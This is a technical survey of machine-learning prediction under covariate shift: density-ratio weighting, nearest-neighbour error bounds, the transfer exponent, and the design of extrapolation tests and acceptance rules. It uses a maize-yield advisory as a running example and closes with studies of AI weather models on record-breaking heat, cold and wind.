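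*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes full weighting as unbiased but numerically unstable. It lists a compromise, also from Shimodaira, that replaces w with w^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. In the normal example, w^λ is, up to a constant, the right weight for a shift of λm. With m = 2 and λ = 0.5, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 368 instead of 18, but the engineer has fitted the predictor to a climate that moved only half as far.

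### Which predictors gain from weighting

Weighting the fit helps a predictor that is too simple to follow the true curve. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) explains that an unweighted fit is the most precise if the model has the correct form, and that a weighted fit suits the new population better if the form is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) states in its title that an unweighted fit is enough when the form is correct.

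Suppose all coming maize seasons fall between 30 and 32 °C. A straight line through all 31 past seasons predicts 0.5 t/ha too little at 30 °C and 0.68 t/ha too much at 32 °C. Weighting removes the 20 cooler seasons and leaves 11 that lie exactly on the decline, so a line fitted to them makes no error in this range. A model with the correct form, flat and then falling, would have fitted these seasons without weighting. If the yields had some random scatter, weighting would only have removed 20 seasons that were useful for fitting that model.

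Weighting past cases by their density ratio has little effect on a k-NN prediction, because the prediction averages only cases near the new input, and cases close together have almost the same density ratio. When the new input lies outside the range of the past data, even very unequal weights do not help, because a weighted average of past yields cannot fall outside their range. The weights are still useful for estimating a k-NN predictor's average error and for weighted conformal prediction, a method for quantifying uncertainty.

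### The error of a nearest-neighbour prediction

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, bound the k-NN error at any input by the sum of two parts. For a true function f whose slope never exceeds L, their bound becomes

|ŷ(x) − f(x)| ≤ |average noise in the k outcomes| + L · (average distance from x to the k neighbours)

The prediction is the average of f at the neighbours plus the average of their noise, and f at each neighbour differs from f(x) by at most L times its distance from x.

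The maize example has no noise, and its steepest slope is 0.8 t/ha per degree. At 30 °C the five neighbours are on average 0.24 °C away, so the error is at most 0.19 t/ha (the actual error is 0.10). At 35 °C they average 3.4 °C away, and the bound of 0.8 × 3.4 = 2.72 t/ha equals the actual error. Adding more seasons between 26 and 32 °C would bring the neighbours of a 30 °C season closer, but the neighbours of a 35 °C season would still be at least 3 °C away, so the error there would stay at 2.4 t/ha or more however many seasons were added.

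Inside the support, the distance depends on how dense the past cases are around x. With d covariates, roughly n · p(x) · r^d of them lie within a small distance r, which puts the k-th neighbour at a distance of about (k / (n · p(x)))^(1/d). A larger k averages out more noise but brings in more distant cases. The best compromise makes k proportional to (n · p(x))^(2/(2+d)), and the squared error then shrinks in proportion to

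(n · p(x))^(−2/(2+d))

Halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many past cases with one covariate and 8 times as many with four. With one covariate, the squared error is about 100 times larger at an input where past cases are a thousand times sparser.

The new density q(x) does not appear in this formula, so the error of a single prediction depends on how many past cases lie near the input, not on how common that input has become. The new climate affects the average error because it determines how often the system has to predict in regions with few past cases.

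### The transfer exponent

Kpotufe and Martinet summarise this with a number γ, the transfer exponent. It is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · (r/Δ)^γ · Q(B(x, r))

for practically every input x from the new climate and every radius r up to Δ. Here B(x, r) is the set of inputs within distance r of x, and Δ is the largest distance between any two inputs. As the circle around a new input shrinks, γ measures how much faster it loses past cases than new ones.

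If the density ratio has an upper limit, γ is 0. For a case in between, suppose the density of past maize seasons falls in a straight line to zero at 32 °C, while new seasons are spread evenly from 26 to 32 °C. The last 0.6 °C below 32 then contains 10 per cent of the new seasons and 1 per cent of the past ones, and the last 0.06 °C contains 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Each time the radius shrinks tenfold, so does the ratio of past to new seasons, which means that γ = 1. The archive still helps in this case, even though the density ratio has no upper limit.

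If the support of Q extends beyond that of P, γ is infinite, because some small circle contains new cases and no past ones. γ is also infinite if a covariate is constant in the archive but varies in the new climate, as when the archive covers only a few years with nearly the same carbon dioxide concentration. If the covariate instead varies in the archive and is constant in the new climate, γ can be finite, and the archive can still support predictions.

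The main theorem concerns yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the yield will fall below the advice threshold. Suppose there are n past cases and m cases with known outcomes from the new climate. If the chance of a "yes" changes with bounded slope and new inputs cover their range fairly evenly, the error in excess of the best possible rule shrinks as a power of

n^(d₀/(d₀+γ)) + m, with d₀ = 2 + d

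Apart from constant factors, n past cases are therefore worth n^(d₀/(d₀+γ)) cases from the new climate. With one covariate, 1,000 past cases are worth 1,000 new ones when γ = 0, 178 when γ = 1, 32 when γ = 3, and one when γ is infinite. When γ is large, a few dozen new cases can be worth more than a long archive of past ones.

Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case, even if it knows both input distributions exactly. Ordinary unweighted k-NN achieves the rate with a suitable k. Knowing the density ratio exactly would therefore not improve k-NN's rate, and neither would any number of climate projections without outcomes.

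Nobody knows γ in practice, so they also give a procedure for requesting the outcome of a new case only if too few of its nearest neighbours have known outcomes. An agricultural agency could use the same rule to decide where trial plots would be most informative.

Their theory also applies when the archive covers only some of the new cases. If a share ε of new cases lies outside the archive's coverage, the bound on the excess error grows by at most ε. This extra term depends on m but not on n, so only outcomes from the new conditions can reduce it.

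### Heavy tails, unbounded inputs and averages

The transfer exponent assumes that inputs have a limited range. It becomes infinite if the new distribution has a heavier tail than the old one, even when both have the same support. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, replace it with a density ratio exponent, here written κ, for which the integral

∫ q(x) / p(x)^κ dx

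must be finite. A larger κ is better, because it means that the new climate rarely visits places where past cases are sparse. For exponential distributions, κ can be any number below the old mean divided by the new one. With one covariate and a bounded slope, the archive supports the best possible rate whenever κ can exceed 2/3. If daily rainfall amounts were exponentially distributed, their mean could therefore rise by almost half before the rate suffered. Zamolodtchikov and Hang call it surprising that an archive with a lighter tail can still be this informative.

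They also let k vary from input to input, using many neighbours where past cases are dense and few where they are sparse. At κ = 1/2, again with one covariate, their bound on the squared error falls roughly as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/3) for a fixed k, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many cases instead of 1,000 times as many. Varying k does not help when the supports are disjoint, a case their conditions exclude. They point out that the error in that case stays above a constant, however large the archive.

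*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) uses the same integral to derive upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that combining past and new outcomes can give a smaller error than using the better set alone. For exponentially distributed inputs whose mean has doubled, with 10,000 past days and 1,000 new ones, either set alone gives a squared error of 0.01 and the two together give 0.0046, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a good reason to keep data from old seasons after the climate has changed, provided the relation between input and outcome has not. The theory excludes normal distributions because their tails are too light for its conditions. If the past and new inputs have disjoint supports, κ is zero and the upper bound no longer falls as the archive grows. The lower bound does not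 cover this case.

*Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) covers normal distributions but estimates an average over the new climate, such as the mean yield of all coming seasons. The method matches each new input to its nearest past case, copies that case's outcome and averages the results. One neighbour is enough, because the noise averages out over the many new inputs. The main condition is that the mean of w², which also determines the effective sample size, is finite. With one or two covariates and a bounded slope, the squared error of the average then falls as fast as 1/n + 1/m, where m is now the number of new inputs, whose outcomes are unknown. An agency can therefore estimate the average yield of a region much more precisely than the yield of any one field.

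This theory also excludes disjoint supports, because it requires Q to put no mass where P has none. Viel even discards matches beyond a fixed distance, arguing that distant cases contain no relevant information about a general smooth function.

All these results assume that the cases are independent draws. Consecutive days are not independent, so a daily archive probably contains less information than the formulas imply.

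### Why no method can fill an empty region by itself

If the maize archive had ended at 30 °C, it would hold 21 seasons, each with a yield of 8 t/ha, and would not show the decline that begins just above that temperature. Two possible worlds could produce this same archive. In one, yields decline above 30 °C and reach 4 t/ha at 35 °C. In the other, they stay at 8 t/ha. Any method would make the same prediction for 35 °C in both worlds. Because the true values are 4 t/ha apart, that prediction must be wrong by at least 2 t/ha in at least one of them.

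The argument applies to every algorithm and to any number of seasons below 30 °C. Since the two worlds could differ by any amount above that temperature, the possible error has no limit. Engelke and colleagues trace the need for added assumptions to work by Stone in 1977. The actual archive reaches 32 °C and includes the start of the decline, but worlds that agree up to 32 °C could still differ by any amount above it.

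Any prediction for 35 °C therefore relies on an assumption, even if nobody chose it. Using k-NN amounts to assuming that yields stay level beyond the edge of the archive, which is implausible for a crop whose yield fell in each of the ten steps leading up to that edge.

### What different assumptions buy

The weakest useful assumption is a limit on how fast yield changes with temperature. If yield never changes by more than 0.8 t/ha per degree, the yield at 35 °C is within 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 t/ha of the 6.4 t/ha recorded at 32 °C, or between 4.0 and 8.8 t/ha. That range includes the advice threshold of 5 t/ha, so the assumption doesn't determine which variety to recommend at 35 °C. It does guarantee that the ordinary variety is the right choice up to 33.75 °C. Archived data can show that a proposed limit is too low but can never confirm that it is high enough.

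Monotonicity gives an upper bound on the yield. If more heat above 30 °C never raises the yield, the yield at 35 °C is at most 6.4 t/ha. This rules out the 6.72 t/ha that k-NN predicts, but any yield from 0 to 6.4 t/ha remains possible. If the decline also never becomes less steep, the yield is at most 6.4 − 2.4 = 4.0 t/ha, and the hardier variety is certainly the right choice. This second assumption is strong, because it would be false if yields levelled off at 6 t/ha.

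When the functional form is known, an engineer can predict a single value, with an error that shrinks as the archive grows. Suppose agronomists know that yields are flat up to 30 °C and then fall in a straight line. The engineer then has only two numbers to estimate, the level and the slope, and can use all 31 seasons to do so. If yields scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha, the prediction at 35 °C has a standard error of 0.69 t/ha and leads to the wrong advice about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the line fitted to only the ten seasons of the decline.

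Even if the form is known, the archive must contain part of the decline, because data from seasons up to 30 °C alone would not determine the slope. If the assumed form is wrong, the standard error does not account for this. Engelke and colleagues favour extreme value theory, which makes a milder assumption of this kind. Under weak conditions, the tail of a distribution above a high threshold approximately follows a known family of curves, which an engineer can fit to the largest past values and extend beyond them.

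Physics can supply limits that hold at any input. The water in a flood cannot exceed the rain plus whatever the catchment already stored as snow, groundwater or reservoir water. A storm that drops 200 mm on 100 km² adds 20 million m³ of water, even if no recorded storm came close to that size. Such limits are often too loose to settle a decision. A process-based model gives sharper predictions, but it usually contains parameters fitted to past data, and these may not hold in the new conditions. An experiment can also supply the missing outcomes. For example, a trial can grow maize in chambers heated to 35 °C, a temperature that no recorded season has reached, but we must still assume that plants in a field respond as they do in the chamber.

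## Designing a test for conditions the system has not met

If a temperature archive ends at 32 °C, an engineer can't use it to check a prediction at 35 °C directly. The engineer can still hide part of the archive, train the predictor on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden outcomes. The result depends heavily on which part is hidden.

### Why random cross-validation flatters a system

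The usual method is cross-validation, which divides the archive into parts called folds, trains the predictor on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. If cases are assigned to folds at random, almost every test case closely resembles one in the training data. *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales* (2025) lists correlation in space and time as a typical feature of climate data. For example, neighbouring farms go through the same summer, and most of today's snowpack was there yesterday. A predictor can score well on such test cases by repeating the outcome of the similar training case.

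The maize archive has only one record per season, but its seasons lie close together in temperature. If the engineer leaves out one season at a time, the nearest remaining season is always 0.2 °C away, and the k-NN predictor with k = 5 has an average error of 0.05 t/ha (taking the cooler season when two are equally near). At 35 °C, the nearest season is 3 °C away and the error is 2.72 t/ha, more than 50 times as large.

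*The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a random forest that maps plant species richness in South America. The survey plots are clustered, so a plot is generally much closer to its nearest neighbouring plot than a point on the map is to its nearest plot. Random cross-validation folds reproduced the short distances between plots and gave much better scores than folds that reproduced the longer distances from map points to plots.

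The kNNDM method builds the second kind of fold by sorting the plots into clusters and merging these into folds in many different ways. It keeps the version whose distances from test plots to training plots best match the distances from the places to be mapped to the training plots. For a changing climate, an engineer should measure distance in inputs such as temperature and rainfall, as well as in kilometres. If most inputs in use will be familiar, a test made up of distant cases makes the system look worse than it is.

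### Hold-outs from mild to severe

| What the engineer holds out | What this simulates | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | Another case from seasons and places already on file | Anything new |
| Whole years | A new season in the same climate | Seasons outside the past range |
| Whole regions | A new place, or a cool region's future if the held-out region is warmer | Heat beyond that of the warmest region |
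| The hottest or driest years | A record-breaking season | Larger jumps than those on file |
| Everything beyond a chosen value | An archive that ended earlier, followed by a warmer climate | Whatever begins beyond the most extreme case on file |

Holding out whole years ensures that near-identical cases from the same season are not split between the training and test data. For avalanches, the natural unit to hold out is the whole winter, since a weak layer in the snow can persist for weeks. But a held-out year may still closely match another year. In the maize archive, every season has such a match.

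Testing across regions can provide larger differences in climate. Agana Navarro and colleagues suggest training on one climate regime, such as the mid-latitudes, and testing on another, such as the tropics. A failure on this test is hard to interpret, because the warm region may also have different soils and crop varieties. These may change the relation the predictor learned in ways that warming alone would not in the cool region.

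Holding out the hottest years is stricter, but a predictor that uses daily temperatures can still learn from hot days in ordinary summers. If the engineer removes every day above 35 °C from the training data, whatever the year, the predictor must extrapolate on each test day above that temperature.

Held-out cases can also leak into training. If the engineer scales temperatures by the mean and spread of the whole archive, the held-out temperatures influence the training inputs. Leakage also occurs when an engineer compares 20 settings on the test cases and reports the best score. Meyer and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on separate validation data and selecting the final test set beforehand, by the same rules as the folds.

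### The maize advisory at different cut-offs

Suppose the engineer trains on the 21 seasons up to 30 °C and tests at 32 °C. Every training yield is 8 t/ha, so k-NN, the forest, the boosted trees, both kinds of line and a Gaussian process with the archive average as its prior mean all predict 8 t/ha. The true yield is 6.4 t/ha, so they are all wrong by 1.6 t/ha. Switching between these predictors would not reduce the error, because the training seasons contain no sign of the decline.

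Moving the cut-off by one degree changes the verdict:

| Trained up to | Tested at | True yield | k-NN, k = 5 | Local line, last five seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 °C | 30 °C | 8.0 t/ha | 8.0 t/ha | 8.0 t/ha |
| 30 °C | 31 °C | 7.2 t/ha | 8.0 t/ha | 8.0 t/ha |
| 31 °C | 32 °C | 6.4 t/ha | 7.52 t/ha | 6.4 t/ha |

An engineer who ran only the test at 30 °C would approve both predictors, and both would fail one degree higher. An engineer who ran only the test at 32 °C would approve the local line. When trained on the full archive, which extends to 32 °C, the line looks perfect, but it would look the same if the crop failed completely above 34 °C. A successful test one degree beyond the training data is therefore evidence about the next degree only if no new effect on the crop begins there, and that assumption has to come from agronomy.

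The archive also limits how far beyond the training range the engineer can test. A season of 35 °C is 3 °C warmer than any in the archive, and the only way to test a step of that size is to train on seasons up to 29 °C and test at 32 °C. That training set again contains no decline.

### Simulated futures as the truth

A pseudo-reality test avoids this limit by taking the outcomes from a simulation. The engineer trains the predictor on a climate model's simulated past and tests it on the same model's simulated future, where every "true" value is known. For the maize advisory, a climate model would supply the temperatures and a process-based crop model would supply the yields. The simulated future should shift the inputs realistically and include the mechanisms that could harm the crop, but it does not have to come true.

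Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, used the output of five climate models in this way. They tested four emulators, learned predictors that imitate a climate model at a fraction of the cost, on monthly temperature and rainfall. In the baseline, the emulators trained on 1850–2014 and on three emissions scenarios up to 2100, and the test was a fourth, moderate scenario. Navarro and colleagues then changed what they held out:

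- With training on 1850–2014 and testing on 2015–2023, errors mostly fell, by up to 25 per cent, and never rose by more than 2 per cent.
- With the lowest-emission scenario held out, the error of one emulator, ClimaX, rose by up to 137 per cent. Another, ConvLSTM, stayed within about 4 per cent of its baseline.
- With the second-highest scenario held out, the error of a third emulator, U-Net, fell by 11 to 25 per cent.

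The lower errors for 2015–2023 are weak evidence of robustness. Those nine years directly follow the training period, so they are an easier test than the baseline, which runs to 2100. The lower error for the second-highest scenario is also at least partly due to an easier test, because the training data included scenarios with higher and lower emissions. An advisory system that has learned only from observations has no simulated futures in its archive. To test it fairly, the engineer should train on the simulated past alone.

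Agana Navarro and colleagues also propose testing on climate models that differ in structure from those used in training. A pass in one simulated world may depend on that world's rules. For example, the local line will pass if the simulated crop declines in a straight line but fail if the crop dies at 34 °C. Running both versions shows which assumption the advice depends on. A failure is generally more informative than a pass, because a predictor that fails on a simplified crop is unlikely to do better on a real one.

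A simpler variant applies the same amount of warming everywhere. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming* (2025) describes uniform sea surface warming as a fundamental benchmark in climate research. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, object that the test is physically unrealistic because real warming is uneven. They also have doubts about full simulations, because covering the uncertainty takes many computationally demanding runs, and even those may not contain the shifts that actually occur.

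### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

One way to test a predictor on conditions it has not met is to train it on the cool season and test it on the warm one. Every archive of year-round weather already contains this large shift. The idea comes from climate research, where scientists have used the seasonal temperature cycle to narrow estimates of long-term warming.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues checked whether success across seasons goes with success across decades. Their data were a monthly reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2025. The task was to predict the logarithm of each month's precipitation at a grid point from the air temperature near the surface, the height of the 500 hPa pressure level and the water vapour in the air column. They drew 200 neural network designs at random, with two to six hidden layers, and trained each design separately for two tests:

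- In the seasonal test, the network trained on the cooler season of all years and predicted the warmer season.
- In the climate-change test, it trained on all months of 1979–1988 and predicted all months of 2019–2025.

They repeated this in the northern and southern tropics (0–20° latitude) and the northern and southern mid-latitudes (30–60°). After discarding designs that had trained poorly, they correlated the remaining designs' test errors across seasons with their test errors across four decades. The correlation was positive in all four regions and statistically significant in three.

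In *Beyond In-Distribution Skill* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner, 2026), the seasonal shift is larger than the one from climate change, but the seasonal test fails as a proxy for the climate-change test where climate change has had too little effect to separate good designs from bad ones. To detect this, the paper divides each network's test error by its training error. If this ratio is nearly the same for all designs in the climate-change test, the differences between them are mostly noise, and so is any correlation with the seasonal test. The warning sign is therefore a low interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the ratios).

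They present the ratio as a check that an engineer can make in advance. However, calculating it for the climate-change test requires outcomes from the later period, which the proxy is supposed to replace. The ratio can show whether the proxy has worked for the warming so far, but not whether it will work for future warming.

The result also concerns only rankings, so a good seasonal score can help an engineer choose between network designs but does not give the size of the error in a warmer climate. All 200 designs belonged to one family and performed one task, so we do not know whether the test would correctly rank a forest against a local line. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat the change of seasons as covariate shift because physical laws are the same all year. This reasoning holds if the inputs describe the atmosphere completely. With only three inputs, the same values could occur with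 different amounts of rain in January and July, and the test would then mix covariate shift with a change in the relation between inputs and rain.

Testing across seasons does not work for some advisory systems. Maize has no winter yields, and avalanche archives are unreliable in summer, as the Davos patrol found. The method is better suited to systems that predict river levels or daily temperatures.

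A second tool from the same work is useful in every kind of hold-out. Hot seasons may be harder to predict than cool ones even for a predictor that knows them well, so a larger error does not by itself prove a failure to extrapolate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore calculate a relative error:

relative error = error on B after training on A / error on B after training on B

Here A and B are groups of cases, and the test cases from B are always new to the predictor. If a predictor trained on cool months has an error of 3 in hot months, and one trained on other hot months has an error of 2, the relative error is 1.5. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied this measure to 336 networks trained on single seasons of a climate simulation. The relative error generally rose with the distance between the two seasons' input distributions, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions. It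 was sometimes below 1, because for certain cloud variables networks trained on autumn predicted summer better than networks trained on summer.

### What to measure besides average error

An average score can hide a pattern that matters for the advice. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026), which describes a model trained to imitate an ocean model, reports that scores averaged over a full year hid a pronounced seasonal cycle in the error. Errors in temperature and in surface water movement had opposite cycles, so no season was best for both.

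For extrapolation, the most useful breakdown is bias by distance beyond the training data. When the maize engineer trains k-NN on seasons up to 31 °C and tests it on the five hotter seasons, the average error is 0.8 t/ha. The error rises from 0.48 t/ha at 0.2 °C beyond the training data to 1.12 t/ha at 1 °C beyond, an increase of 0.8 t/ha per degree, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, the predictor would be 3.52 t/ha too high at 35 °C.

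Missed alerts are cases in which the system should have changed its advice and did not. The maize archive contains none, because no recorded yield is below the advice threshold of 5 t/ha. The engineer can raise the threshold to 7 t/ha for the test. Four seasons fall below that, all hotter than 31 °C. k-NN trained on seasons up to 31 °C predicts 7.52 t/ha for each and misses all four, while the local line catches them all. The engineer should also count false alarms, because a system that always recommends the hardier variety never misses an alert.

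Four successes prove little. If a system misses a share m of all alerts, its chance of catching n independent ones in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system catches every event in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 53 per cent with four independent events, and it takes 29 to bring the limit below 10 per cent. The number of independent events is often much smaller than the number of test cases. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026) tests a learned forecasting system for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, on 394 forecasts. At 12 months ahead, 48 of these are for months with at least moderate El Niño conditions, but the observed record contains only 11 separate runs of such months, and some of those runs belong to the same event. If a system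 caught all 48, counting them as independent would give a limit of about 6 per cent, while even 11 independent events would lower the limit only to 24 per cent.

A test should also report coverage separately for unfamiliar cases. Suppose a system gives 90 per cent intervals and the test contains 90 familiar seasons and 10 unfamiliar ones. If the intervals contain the true yield in 87 of the familiar seasons and 3 of the unfamiliar ones, overall coverage is 90 per cent, but coverage in the unfamiliar seasons is only 30 per cent.

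Finally, the engineer needs a reference forecast to compare the predictor with. Skill is one minus the ratio of the predictor's average error to the reference's, so a positive value means that the predictor is better. In the test from 31 °C upwards, climatology predicts the average training yield of 7.91 t/ha every time, and k-NN has a skill of 0.33 against it despite missing every alert. Climatology is easy to beat in a changing climate because it is also tied to the past. If a process-based model had the right form but put the decline at 0.7 t/ha per degree instead of 0.8, its average error would be 0.16 t/ha, and the skill of k-NN against it would be −4.

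### Writing the acceptance rule first

With so many possible cut-offs and measures, someone who wants to release a system can usually find a test that it passes. An acceptance rule prevents this if the people responsible agree on it before anyone sees the results. For the maize advisory, it might read as follows:

- **Scope:** The rule decides whether the system may advise on seasons up to 1 °C hotter than any on file.
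- **Tests:** Train on seasons up to 30 °C and, separately, up to 31 °C. Each time, test on all seasons up to 1 °C hotter. The system must pass both tests.
- **Bias:** For seasons more than 0.5 °C beyond the training data, the average error is at most 0.3 t/ha in either direction.
- **Missed alerts:** The system catches every season below 7 t/ha, and there are at least 29 independent ones, counting outcomes from other regions or field trials.
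- **Coverage:** The 90 per cent intervals contain the true yield in at least 80 per cent of the unfamiliar seasons.
- **Skill:** The average error is smaller than that of climatology and that of the process-based model.
- **Failure:** If the system fails on any point, it issues the fallback for every season hotter than the record.

The limits should follow from the decision. With a slope of 0.8 t/ha per degree, a bias of 0.3 t/ha shifts the temperature at which the advice changes by about 0.4 °C. Agronomists can judge whether farmers could accept that shift. The number of events follows from the miss rate the agency will accept, which here is 10 per cent.

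The local line fails this rule. It has no bias after training up to 31 °C, but after training up to 30 °C its average error in the outer half-degree is 0.64 t/ha. The archive also has only four of the 29 seasons needed to judge missed alerts. The 30 °C test is still relevant because the full archive may contain no sign of a collapse at 34 °C, just as the data up to 30 °C contained no sign of the decline that followed. An engineer who saw these results before setting the rule might argue for dropping the test because the full archive does include that decline. To advise beyond 32 °C, the agency needs outcomes from hotter fields or heated chambers, and until it has them the rule requires the fallback.

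## What tests on real extremes have found

A hold-out test cannot include cases more extreme than those in the archive. Some learned predictors have since run on more extreme weather, so researchers can compare their predictions with the outcomes. Most of this evidence comes from weather forecasting, where a single year brings many thousands of local records. Crop prediction provides less, because each season adds only one outcome per county.

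### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues tested AI weather models, which are neural networks that learn from past weather to forecast the coming days. The models had learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each of 244,450 grid cells on land, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over the period 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond the limit for its month counted as a record, so a warm January day could be a heat record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each cell and half-day counted separately.

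One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

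The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES only slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its error on cold records hardly grew. Zhang and colleagues compare the AI models' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The k-NN predictor in the maize advisory has a hard cap of this kind.

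The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred. Lowering the warning threshold would catch more records, but HRES raised fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught. The AI models tended to be wrong about the same events, probably because they were trained on the same data, so forecasters should not treat agreement between several of them as independent confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues name several limits of their test. It covers two years and leaves out rainfall, for which ERA5 has large regional biases. One heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer independent events than records. The version of GraphCast they tested on 2020 had also been trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of its "records" may have fallen within the range of its training data. They conclude that weather services should keep running physics-based and AI models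 side by side.

### How much of the shortfall comes from selecting records

Most of these AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 42 °C are equally likely, a forecast of 39 °C minimises the expected squared error, but it is 3 °C too low whenever 42 °C occurs. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, with its natural variability.

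A short calculation shows how this affects a test on records. Let V be the variance of temperature around its normal value and E the mean squared error of the forecasts, and assume that forecasts and outcomes follow normal distributions. A perfect forecast of the average then has a covariance of V − E with the outcome. A forecast with full natural variability and the same E has a covariance of V − E/2. When the actual temperature is y degrees above normal, the expected shortfalls are

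- forecast of the average: (E/V) · y
- forecast with full variability: (E/2V) · y

Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C and both forecasts have a typical error of 1.6 °C. On a day 10 °C above normal, the forecast of the average will be 1.6 °C too low and the other 0.8 °C too low. On a day 12.5 °C above normal, the shortfalls will be 2.0 and 1.0 °C. The forecasts are equally accurate over all days, but the forecast of the average looks clearly worse on extreme days, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the departure from normal, without any cap.

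Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, raise the same objection to the conclusion that AI models cannot extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases that both models had forecast as records. HRES still had smaller errors, and choosing cases by their outcome does not easily explain that result.

The slope of the shortfall can help separate the two explanations. In the example above, selection alone adds 0.16 °C of shortfall for each further degree, while a hard cap would add a full degree. An engineer can calculate E/V from ordinary forecasts and check whether the shortfall on records grows faster than this ratio.

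### The choice of reference data

Zhang and colleagues tested the standard AI models against ERA5, but tested HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start. This is common practice, but it means the models were not predicting quite the same numbers. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather alongside HRES, all against the ECMWF analysis, and HRES again did better on record-breaking events.

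Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and checked every model against both ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when checked against ERA5 but did worse than HRES when checked against the ECMWF analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence for a real weakness in the AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature, although some of the gap in wind may arise because forecasting the average smooths out sharp peaks.

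The two reference datasets, ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis, often differ on whether a record occurred. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted 622,799 record heat values for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the differences were in mountains and along coasts, where the higher-resolution ECMWF analysis shows detail that ERA5 smooths out.

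*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates all models in the same way to avoid the mismatch between types of forecast. It turns each model's single predictions into the probabilities that best fit the observed outcomes, then scores those probabilities. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models were potentially more accurate on record-breaking events than the physics-based ones. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, the recalibration uses the same outcomes as the test. The result shows how much useful information the forecasts contain, but a weather service could not count on the same accuracy for future records.

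### Forecasts that give probabilities

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the current record, the estimated probability of a new record is 20 per cent. This probability is more useful to a warning service than a single forecast value, because a new record can be likely enough to justify a warning even when the average forecast is below the current record.

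Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also tested the IFS after a simple statistical correction of its average and spread, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

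| Heat records in 2022 | IFS | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records per forecast record, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The AI ensembles did better overall than both the original and the corrected IFS. The correction alone removed most of the missed records, which means many of the misses came from IFS members that were too close together and too cool. But the corrected IFS predicted too many records because it assumed a normal distribution, which gave too much probability to extreme heat.

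These results used the ECMWF analysis as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the IFS had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles improved the Brier score for station records by 7 to 19 per cent, but 50 to 52 per cent of those records were still hotter than every ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS. A station can be hotter than the average of its grid cell, so a local service can expect many more misses than the table shows unless it adjusts the forecasts to its own stations.

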